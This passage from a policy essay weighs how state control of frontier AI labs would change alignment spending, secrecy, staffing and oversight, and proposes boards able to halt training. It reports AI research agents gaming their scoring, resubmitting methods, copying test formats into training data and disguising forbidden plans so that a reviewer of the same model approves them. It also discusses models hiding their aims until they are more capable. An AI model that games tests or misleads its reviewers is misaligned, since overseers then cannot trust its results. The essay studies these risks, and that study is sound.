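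The appeals court's worry about Anthropic's influence over Claude resembles a worry about hidden loyalty. The Pentagon responded by dropping the supplier, which costs much less than learning how to inspect a model. A government that owned its only frontier lab couldn't do that. It would have to trust its own model or pay for research that could justify the trust, so nationalization might well increase its demand for this kind of alignment work.

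### A weapon that disobeys is a liability

Supporters of state control reply that the military needs alignment as much as anyone. A drone that ignores a recall order can kill the soldiers it is meant to protect or start an unintended war. Military systems also face enemies who look for ways to make them fail. A flaw that would almost never show up in an office could appear in every battle once the enemy had found it. A military therefore has more reason than most companies to pay for reliability, as the US Navy did with its submarines.

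Current American policy partly supports this reply. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires testing of their hardware and software. Operators must also be trained to understand what a system can and can't do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Covered weapons need one review before formal development and another before use, but neither covers early research. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

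The military is also cautious about AI in its own software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect in September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person has to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

The most direct support comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed in June 2026. It tells national security agencies to adopt only AI designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to prioritize research on these qualities. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that the system pursues given objectives. That is very close to a definition of alignment, and it does not limit the research to today's systems.

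Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a turn toward caution, driven partly by evidence of models getting around their guardrails. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes it as putting rapid adoption first. Both interpretations fit the text, because Trump ordered both faster adoption and more rigorous testing.

The deadlines give a better idea of which alignment work would get money. Agencies had 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risks. The research on steerability has no deadline or budget and depends on what Congress provides. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, which include talent, compute and research. Ordering a test for hidden aims won't help if nobody knows how to detect them.

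Hegseth's strategy suggests the opposite. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define "alignment," and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices rather than the subject of AI alignment research. His instructions on testing are clearer evidence. He wanted to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

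Trump's memorandum came later and carries more authority, but its effect so far is hard to tell. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and no new version appears to be public. A Senate committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also encourages the military to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

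These rules all suggest that a military pays to make sure a system works before deploying it. They give much less reason to think it would pay to align systems that don't exist yet. A model that hid its aims until it was far more capable could pass every field test and stay in use for years without causing the kind of failure that worries a commander.

### Effects on the alignment share

Military fear of disobedient weapons would raise the share of resources spent on alignment, while deadlines and funding based on use would lower it. In peacetime, the share would probably stay about the same or rise a little, especially if the project counted testing each weapon as alignment. In a war or an acute crisis, it would probably fall, because commanders could then claim that every chip used for research meant more deaths.

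This estimate rests on how the Pentagon behaves as a buyer, and an owner couldn't leave alignment research to its suppliers.

### Effects on the mix of alignment work

Military ownership's effect on which alignment work gets funded is easier to predict than its effect on total spending. A military owner would favor work on making models reliable, detecting hidden loyalties and preventing unauthorized actions. It would do less to make models refuse harmful orders, and it would find research on aligning far more capable systems the easiest to postpone.

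This could leave the project less prepared for such systems even if its alignment share rose. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research resources on alignment, and 40% of that goes to research on far more capable systems. A state project spends 8% on alignment but gives only 15% of that to the same research. The state project's alignment share is a third higher, but it spends only 1.2% of its total resources on far more capable systems, compared with the company's 2.4%. To match the company without changing how it divides its alignment spending, the state would have to raise its alignment share to 16%.

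This comparison is too harsh on the state project, because work on today's systems also teaches something about future ones. Let t be how much a unit of such work teaches about far more capable systems, compared with a unit of research aimed at them directly. The useful effort, as a percentage of all resources, is then

company: 2.4 + 3.6t

state project: 1.2 + 6.8t.

The state project learns more if t is above 0.375. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured t, but it depends on which military problems the project works on. For research on detecting hidden loyalties, t could plausibly be above the threshold, since a far more capable model might hide its aims in similar ways. It would probably be well below the threshold for work on keeping drones obedient when an enemy jams their signals.

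## Secrecy, expertise and the usefulness of what is spent

A state project could work on the right alignment problems with plenty of chips and still learn less than a company would. Productivity, the q in R × a × q, depends on who does the research and who can check it. Nationalization could lower q by classifying the work, which cuts researchers off from each other. It could also lose experienced staff who don't want a government job or can't get a security clearance.

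### What classification does to research

Classified programs usually follow a "need to know" rule, so people see only the information their job requires. Suppose a team finds a training method that seems to stop models from hiding their aims. If the team publishes it, researchers elsewhere can try it on their own models and may discover that it only teaches models to recognize the test. In a classified project, other teams may not know the method exists. The officials who approve it for the next model would then be relying on the inventors' own assessment of it.

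Secrecy probably harms alignment research more than capability research. If a new method makes a model better at programming, the model's test scores rise, however few people know about the method. An alignment method can look successful and be worthless, and discovering this often takes someone who wants to prove the method wrong.

Outside researchers would lose the most, because they can study only the models they can access. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Classification could extend that to years. Universities and charities would keep testing older models without knowing whether their results held for the newest ones.

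The US government has already moved toward secrecy in its own AI testing. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing office, to stop issuing public reports on models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. President Trump had just signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help later researchers.

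By November, the center had been renamed CAISSI and had stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The halt wasn't total, since NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. Even basic facts about the testing are now hard to get. For example, the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

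These decisions show how easily security agencies can restrict publication once they take an interest. They don't prove that officials would classify alignment research too, because there is a stronger reason to hide a model's ability to break into computers than to hide whether a training method makes it honest.

### Companies keep secrets too

Private labs already hide their training methods from each other, and *Training AGI in Secret* predicts that whoever leads the first project to build human-level AI will keep it secret for longer than usual while using it to automate research. Merging three rival labs into one government project might even reduce secrecy between their alignment teams, who could read each other's results if officials let them.

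Government staff can also get access that outsiders lack. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find.

Unlike a classified project, a company can decide to publish at any time, and its employees can leave and complain. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. An employee of a classified project could go to prison for supporting such a warning with details.

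The case for secrecy is that rivals read published research and steal unpublished research. In 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep fission results from the Nazis, while Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never become secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes an account of their dispute in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* that argues for much tighter security at AI companies. A 2025 article in *War on the Rocks* cites a finding that attackers could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000.

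Better security could be worth a considerable loss of productivity. By the earlier calculation, a theft that cut a six-month lead to four months would lower the maximum share a project could spend on alignment over one year from 53% to 37%. Preventing that theft would therefore justify a fall in q of up to about 30%.

A developer can guard its models without hiding its alignment research. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes keeping capability methods secret while publishing alignment methods. Interpretability tools, tests and monitoring results reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Other methods improve both alignment and capabilities, so researchers publishing them would have to leave out some details or accept that rivals gain a little. Either a state project or a company could adopt this policy. However, security officials might not approve publication in doubtful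 cases, because they would be blamed for a leak but get no credit if a university used the published results to make a discovery.

### Staff numbers and pay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff, and an advertisement for its director's job puts its total staff at about 200. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would put the American center below 70. The leading companies don't appear to publish comparable counts of alignment researchers, but in a single transfer in November, Anthropic moved about as many people to safety work as AISI lists as technical staff.

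AISI's pay is high for a government body. An October 2025 advertisement on IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered between £125,000 and £145,000. The base salary was only £68,770, and a "technical talent allowance" made up the rest. At the top of the range, the institute had to more than double the base salary to compete for researchers. The standard American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, similar to AISI's top offer, although agencies have some special powers to pay more.

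Company pay is harder to compare because much of it can come as shares. At a company worth about $2 trillion, an early employee's shares could easily be worth more than a lifetime of government salary. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, dismisses the idea that a public AI program could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff". He thinks experts will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

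His criticism applies most clearly to a government that tries to build a frontier lab from nothing. A government that nationalized a company would inherit its staff but would have to keep them.

Small government teams can still do good work. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, in which case the companies could use them but other researchers couldn't.

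Politics has also made the American center a risky place to work. In April, Transformer reported, the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. Good pay wouldn't reassure a researcher who feared losing the job over a previous employer.

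### Foreign researchers and security clearances

A secret American project would have to exclude many current researchers or make exceptions for them, because full security clearances normally go only to US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a July 2023 estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated in other countries. The first 11 researchers Meta announced for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

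These figures exaggerate the clearance problem, because many immigrants have become citizens. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Among those working at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin, 87 were still at US institutions six years later. Some of the 87 are presumably citizens by now, though officials might still hesitate to clear someone with close family in China. The share of alignment researchers who couldn't get a clearance is unknown but could be well below half.

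The government briefly tried something close to a nationality rule. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all customers, as well as its own foreign staff. The department lifted the rule on 30 June. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans*, adds that people drafting the earlier executive order had discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

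For those 18 days, many researchers at an American company couldn't use its best models. The episode supports the worry about clearances, but it happened to a private company, so staying private offers only partial protection.

Just Security recommends matching each employee's security screening to the damage they could do. Most employees would need only basic screening. Staff who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would have their foreign contacts examined more closely, and the few who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards would face the strictest checks. This would avoid excluding most foreign employees. But alignment researchers often need access to unreleased models and their internals, so they would probably face stricter checks more often than, say, website engineers.

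Britain shows that a government can be more flexible. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But its usual clearance requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. The research scientist post advertised in 2025 required the usual clearance and a willingness to apply for the highest.

### Would the staff stay?

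Nobody appears to have surveyed frontier researchers about whether they would stay if AI development were nationalized. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes one prediction that a significant number would work elsewhere if the US government restricted publishing, but this is only an opinion. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* quotes and disputes a passage in which Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location. Some would surely object to the move, and others to military work.

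Very few scientists left the Manhattan Project, even after Germany was out of the race. But the country was at war, and no rival employer was offering them much more money. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost both of its leaders after executives refused its requests for compute. A state project that gave alignment researchers the compute they asked for might keep people whom higher pay alone wouldn't.

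The government could also make leaving less attractive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Researchers who wanted to work on such models would then have to stay or go abroad. More of them might stay, but no independent lab would be left that could repeat the project's experiments.

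### The contractor-run laboratory

The United States government has long been able to own a laboratory without making its scientists civil servants. In 1943, the Army contracted the University of California to operate Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. The government owned the site, paid for the work and set its purpose, while the university employed the scientists. The original plan was to make them Army officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that scientists couldn't work properly under military command. The university ran the laboratory alone until 2006 and is now one of three partners in the organization that runs it.

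For AI, this arrangement would avoid slow government hiring and civil-service pay limits. It would also put an employer between researchers and politicians, which might have protected someone in Burns's position. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a similar body for the Commerce Department, because no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to do all the AI work the administration wants. Lockwood points out that the government's supercomputing programs already depend heavily on contractors.

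An AI company hired as the contractor could keep its staff and perhaps go on paying them in shares, but the model of Hart and colleagues suggests it would have reason to deliver measurable capabilities and neglect alignment. A university contractor would have no shareholders to please, but it couldn't pay its staff in shares.

Neither kind of contractor would avoid clearances or classification. Los Alamos reduced the damage from secrecy by letting its scientists talk to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict separation between groups, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory. This openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, pass the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

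Security concerns could also stop work. In July 2004, the laboratory's director halted nearly all operations after two computer disks with secret data seemed to be missing, and some work didn't resume for about six months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed.

A contractor-run laboratory doesn't have to exclude foreigners from everything. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, according to a letter from senators, as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access to US national laboratories in recent years. But the senators wanted to end this access, so an AI project that relied on such an exception could lose it with little warning.

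### How much more the state would have to spend

Suppose secrecy lowers the productivity of alignment research by 25%, and the loss of staff lowers what is left by 20%. Together they reduce q to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of its former value, a fall of 40%. To match the private result, the state must then spend

1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

times as much on alignment. If the company gave safety 6% of its research compute, as Anthropic does, a state project of the same size would have to give it 10%. The 40% is an assumption, since nobody has measured either loss.

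This calculation understates how much the state would need to spend, because it assumes that twice the spending yields twice the knowledge, while Gan's model has strongly diminishing returns. How much more the state would need depends on whether the loss affects only the half of safety learning that uses dedicated compute, or everything the lab learns.

| Fall in productivity | Spending needed if returns are constant | With Gan's returns, loss in dedicated research only | With Gan's returns, loss in all safety learning |
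|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 2.8 times | 5.4 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |

If productivity fell by 40%, Gan's starting share of 5% would have to rise to between 14% and 27%, which an owner determined to put safety first could manage. If productivity fell by 60%, the share would have to rise to 80% in the worst case, and probably no government with a rival would accept that.

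A merger could recover part of the loss by ending duplication. If a third of the alignment work at three companies repeats what the others have done, 30 units of spending produce 20 units of distinct results. A merged project that spent the same 30 units without duplication, at 60% productivity, would produce 18. It would need to spend 11% more to match the three companies. But some repetition is useful because it helps researchers find each other's mistakes.

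Secrecy and lost staff would slow capability research as well as alignment research. If both became 40% less productive, and only the project's own progress determined how long the window for alignment research lasted, the window would last 1.67 times as long and the project would learn as much about alignment as before. The state would have to spend more only to the extent that alignment research slowed more than capability research. But if a foreign rival is close behind, its progress would close the window on the original date, and the project would learn less about alignment.

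### When AI systems do more of the research

AI research labor weakens the expertise argument in one way, because copies of a model need no salary or clearance and can't resign when the government takes over. *Training AGI in Secret* notes that AI companies will be able to do secret research with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed. A nationalized lab that lost a fifth of its researchers might therefore use chips to run models that do much of those researchers' routine work.

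Someone still has to decide whether the results are right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents looked only at the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the correct flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Finding such a mistake requires examining every step. Alignment research is harder to check than a flight booking because there may be no agreed correct answer, and the model doing the research may be misaligned.

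Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 alignment results a week, and 100 experts can each check five. The project can then rely on 500 results. If 40 of the experts leave, that number falls to 300, and buying 1.67 times as many chips only adds unchecked results. But if the AI systems produce only 200 results a week, the remaining 60 experts can check them all, so the departures don't lower the total. The break-even calculation therefore holds only while computing power, rather than checking, limits the research.

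Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but a model with the same hidden fault as the AI researcher might approve its work. The project would still need people who could notice that, including some outsiders with clearances. It might not need many. Paying 100 experts $2 million a year each would cost $200 million, less than a third of the earlier estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute. A government willing to pay that much could hire them if they agreed to come and its security officials let them see the models.

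## When state control would move AI research labor to alignment

A state project could have expert staff, plenty of chips and permission to show its models to reviewers, and still use nearly all of its AI systems for capability research. Someone must decide to move them to alignment research. The move can happen within a day, but several other conditions must be met before it makes the next system safer, and companies and governments are good at meeting different ones.

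### From an order to a safer system

Whoever controls the computing power has to order AI research labor moved to alignment. A chief executive can do that without asking a legislature, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work this way. A government would usually take longer, because several officials would have to agree there was a problem. But its order could cover every leading American lab at once, whereas a chief executive has to worry that rivals will use the time to overtake the company.

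Researchers then have to turn the order into tasks. "Make the model honest" is too vague for an AI doing the research, which needs something to measure, such as how often a model says things it has reason to think are false when a user pressures it. A poor measure is dangerous because the AI will improve the score whether or not the score means anything. Companies probably choose better measures, since millions of people use their models and run into failures nobody had thought of. A state project that stopped serving the public would see fewer of these failures, but it might be better at testing for hidden loyalties because the state's intelligence agencies know how spies work.

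Chips that a government order assigns to alignment also have to stay there. OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, but the team didn't get it. A government can do better if a law reserves chips for alignment and an auditor can read the computing logs. Without such a law, it may do worse, because a general who wants the chips for an urgent mission is harder to refuse than a product manager.

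People have to check what the AI systems produce, and companies can do this better than governments for now because they employ more of the experts. Companies can also show their results to anyone they like, though they don't always want to. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the blogger Zvi writes that the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

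Finally, the results of alignment research have to affect whether the developer trains its next system. If researchers find that current methods would fail on a stronger model and the training run starts on schedule anyway, their work loses most of its value. Neither private labs nor governments can be relied on to delay the run. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but Zvi objects that he never explains how the company would find out. A government could give an independent body the power to stop the run, or it could let the project's managers judge their own work, as NASA did.

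Each stage depends on the one before, so one weak stage can undo the rest. If all five work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole process works 59% of the time. If the results affect the training decision only 20% of the time, that falls to 13%. These figures are a little too pessimistic, since a better training method is useful even when nobody delays anything for it. Still, a government that moved half of its chips to alignment and ignored the findings would gain much less than one would expect from its budget.

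### What AI researchers have already done

The best evidence that AI systems can do alignment work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by clever prompts. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could read each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

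Each failure had three to five public tests. A new method's score on a test was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

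For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly reduced the bad behavior in longer simulated conversations. This is better evidence than the public test results because nobody had used those conversations to select a method.

The comparison with human researchers covers seven of the ten failures. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety, submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

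This wasn't a fair contest, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. The human researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random noise alone would be expected to put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Researchers at frontier developers might have done better than these volunteers, with more time and stronger incentives. A fairer test would give people the same chips and the same 48 hours. Two of the three researchers who ran the study were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship program, and Anthropic sells the model that did well.

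The cost of the agents may matter more than how they performed against people. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours. That excludes the chips for training, but the 150 trials needed only about 75 chip-hours. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. Any frontier developer could afford this without changing the share of its resources that goes to alignment, so an owner would have to redirect very little for this kind of work.

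A smaller test is closer to conditions during the window, when developers may need AI systems to help align stronger successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten chosen failures.

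Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a test into the training data, or described a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the reviewer and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have missed faults they shared. Other research on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is a concern for any project that plans to run thousands of agents together.

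The experiment's most important limit is that somebody had already defined each failure and built tests for it. The hardest alignment problems, such as finding out whether a model is hiding what it knows, have no such tests. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is dangerous on these problems because people's flawed judgment lets mistakes through. They also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each trial for those failures would take far longer than half an hour, and alignment could fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

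A large transfer of chips would matter most for slow experiments on very capable models, which people are also worst at checking. Experts seem to be needed mainly for building tests and judging results. AI agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

### Conditions that favor redirection

An owner's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let b be the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that the leaders expect from moving AI labor to alignment, and D how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Let r be the increase in the chance that a rival overtakes them, and C how bad they think that would be. Leaders who weigh only these things will move the labor if

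b × D > r × C.

Suppose officials consider a catastrophe 20 times as bad as losing the race. If moving AI research labor to alignment raises the chance of losing by 30 percentage points, it has to lower the chance of a catastrophe by more than 1.5 points to be worthwhile. If it raises the chance of losing by only 5 points, a reduction of just over 0.25 points is enough.

Leaders have to believe in the risk, or they will estimate b, the benefit of alignment work, at close to zero however good the research is. They need to keep experts who can produce and recognize useful results. They also need outside reviewers, with security clearances where the work is secret, because an assessment by the project's own staff may be too favorable. All three raise the benefit that leaders can reasonably expect.

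A lead has to be known as well as real to lower r, as the missile gap showed. A leader that knows it is ahead can give up part of its lead without being overtaken. A rival whose restraint can be verified lowers r further, because both sides can slow down together. But verification is difficult. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), adding that a country or company that quietly continued could inherit the lead.

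The comparison can also change from week to week. A rumor about a Chinese model might double the leaders' estimate of r, and they could take chips back from alignment before anyone had checked the rumor. A protected alignment share prevents this by making the allocation hard to reverse. A body with the power to block training does the same for the decision about whether to train the next system.

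State ownership meets only a few of these conditions. It gives the government control of the chips, and a merger may lengthen the lead. It also creates a need for reviewers with security clearances but doesn't supply them, and it tends to drive experts away. Whether the government believes in the risk depends on who is in office.

### A board with the power to stop training

The most detailed plan for building these conditions into a state project is Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She proposes what a government should do if it has already decided on a single project, and doesn't argue for or against nationalization.

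Her proposal centers on a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a model with more compute than before, and to use a new model for particular kinds of research. One of her templates is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, at most three of them from one political party. That board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, so she would give the AI board binding authority, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority over reactors.

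Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board's approval before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and before giving a model more access or computing power. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Approval would need a supermajority. If the board had five members and a supermajority meant four votes, members of the president's party couldn't approve a training run alone.

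Any worried employee could also briefly halt a training run, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. She admits that a saboteur could misuse this power, and suggests an alternative in which employees could only request a pause and others would quickly review the request. The president could order a halt too.

Her plan for automated research deals most directly with AI labor. Before AI systems can do most of the research, the project would list safety problems for them to work on and set limits on their authority. It would also cap how much they could speed up development. If development became 30 times faster, she reasons, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The cap would then depend on the number of reviewers. If 25 reviewers were enough at the current pace, a project with 100 could safely go at most four times as fast.

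Another proposal would separate the office that tracks China's progress from the teams that build AI, so that nobody could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Under a further proposal, a national laboratory would develop ways to verify an agreement with China, including chips that block forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. That is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's reference case, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious would probably start too late.

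These proposals are untested, and they borrow from nuclear regulation, aviation and car factories, where people understand the dangers much better. It would also be hard to find board members who understood frontier AI and had no ties to the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that convincing safety cases for much more capable models may be impossible today, and accepts that her rules would then stop the project. A government that had nationalized the labs to beat China would be strongly tempted to change the rules instead. The White House removed the director of its own AI testing center after four days, so board members would need at least fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

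### Four routes to state control

The circumstances of a takeover would determine which of these conditions a project started with. The table shows directions relative to the private labs just before the takeover. These are judgments based on the evidence about secrecy, military aims, official caution and staff. No data exist on any of the four routes.

| Route | Conditions it favors | Conditions it weakens | R | a | q |
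|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime takeover | Retained experts, if they support the war | Protected share, blocking power, outside reviewers, verified restraint | Up | Down | Down |
| Takeover after an AI accident | Belief in the risk, blocking power, protected share | Retained experts, if officials blame them | Flat or down | Up | Unclear |
| Purchase of failing companies | Protected share, outside reviewers | Known lead, if stronger companies stay private | Down | Slightly up | Flat or down |
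| Allied public-private project | Retained experts, outside reviewers, known lead | Quick decisions | Up | Slightly up | Flat or up |

In a war, the government would have the most money to spend on AI and would tolerate the least delay. If it doubled total resources and halved the share for alignment, spending on alignment would stay the same, and any productivity lost to secrecy would mean less alignment research than before. Patriotism might keep scientists on the project, as it did at Los Alamos, but many would be working on weapons. Officials would be less likely to move AI labor to alignment in a war than on any other route to state control, because verifying an enemy's restraint is nearly impossible and every delay would seem to cause more deaths.

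An accident would make leaders believe in the risk, at least for a while. Congress might then pass a protected share for alignment and a strong board within months, and a project that kept them could spend far more on alignment than any company does now. But depending on the type of accident, officials might treat it as a security failure. Alignment research might then get little of the new money, and officials might dismiss the people who best understood what went wrong. Congress would have to pass the protections quickly, since NASA's record suggests that the alarm fades.

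If the state bought failing companies, legislators could set conditions on the purchase without the pressure of an emergency, and employees whose shares had become worthless might find a public salary more attractive. But the companies' collapse would also shrink the research budget, and taxpayers would probably resist restoring it. If OpenAI failed while Google remained healthy, the state would own the weaker competitor. It would have no lead to give up for alignment work, and its best researchers could move to Google.

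A project run jointly by allied governments and companies looks most favorable in theory. The companies could keep their staff, citizens of several countries could get clearances, and an institute such as Britain's could review work it hadn't done itself. Promises could also be harder to break, because no government could cancel the alignment share alone. But the need for agreement would also slow an urgent order to move chips, and China might regard the project as a hostile bloc and speed up. Amodei's preference for joint oversight by democracies is consistent with such a project, although his concern was the abuse of power rather than alignment.

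### A legal minimum for safety research

Governments could try to secure the same conditions by law while leaving the companies private. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, proposed requiring developers to give safety research a minimum share of their compute. This would protect alignment researchers from the weekly competition for chips that OpenAI's Superalignment team lost. It would also protect cautious companies, because their rivals would have to meet the same minimum.

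The main objection is that, in Gan's model, a minimum share achieves much less without a common rule on speed. The share is also hard to measure. If an audit can be wrong by 6% of all compute, as Dean and Larsen's estimate may mean, a company could report a 10% share when its true share is 4%.

A law would have to define safety research before anyone knew which research would help. Zvi doubts that a government could stop a company from gaming even a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic has already written a safety framework for California's law that is separate from the one it uses itself. A company could game its compute accounts in the same way, by keeping one set for the government and another for itself.

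*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a more flexible version. The government would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Beyond that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids setting a fixed percentage before one is needed. But a company could comply by serving more customers, which would slow capability research and give alignment researchers more time but no more resources. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down is worth it, because a badly designed regulation could do more harm than good.

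### A wait before models build their successors

Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using its newest model to work on that model's successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod that keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

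*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) notes that the 14-day rule exempts safety work. For two weeks, Anthropic's alignment researchers can use a better AI assistant than its capability researchers can. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would give its alignment researchers this advantage about 12% of the time, without any transfer of staff. A 60-day wait with the same exemption would raise that to half of the time, and a 90-day wait to three-quarters.

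The exemption is also a loophole. From the first day, a company could classify work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research. An inspector would need to see what the model was doing and decide which jobs were really about safety.

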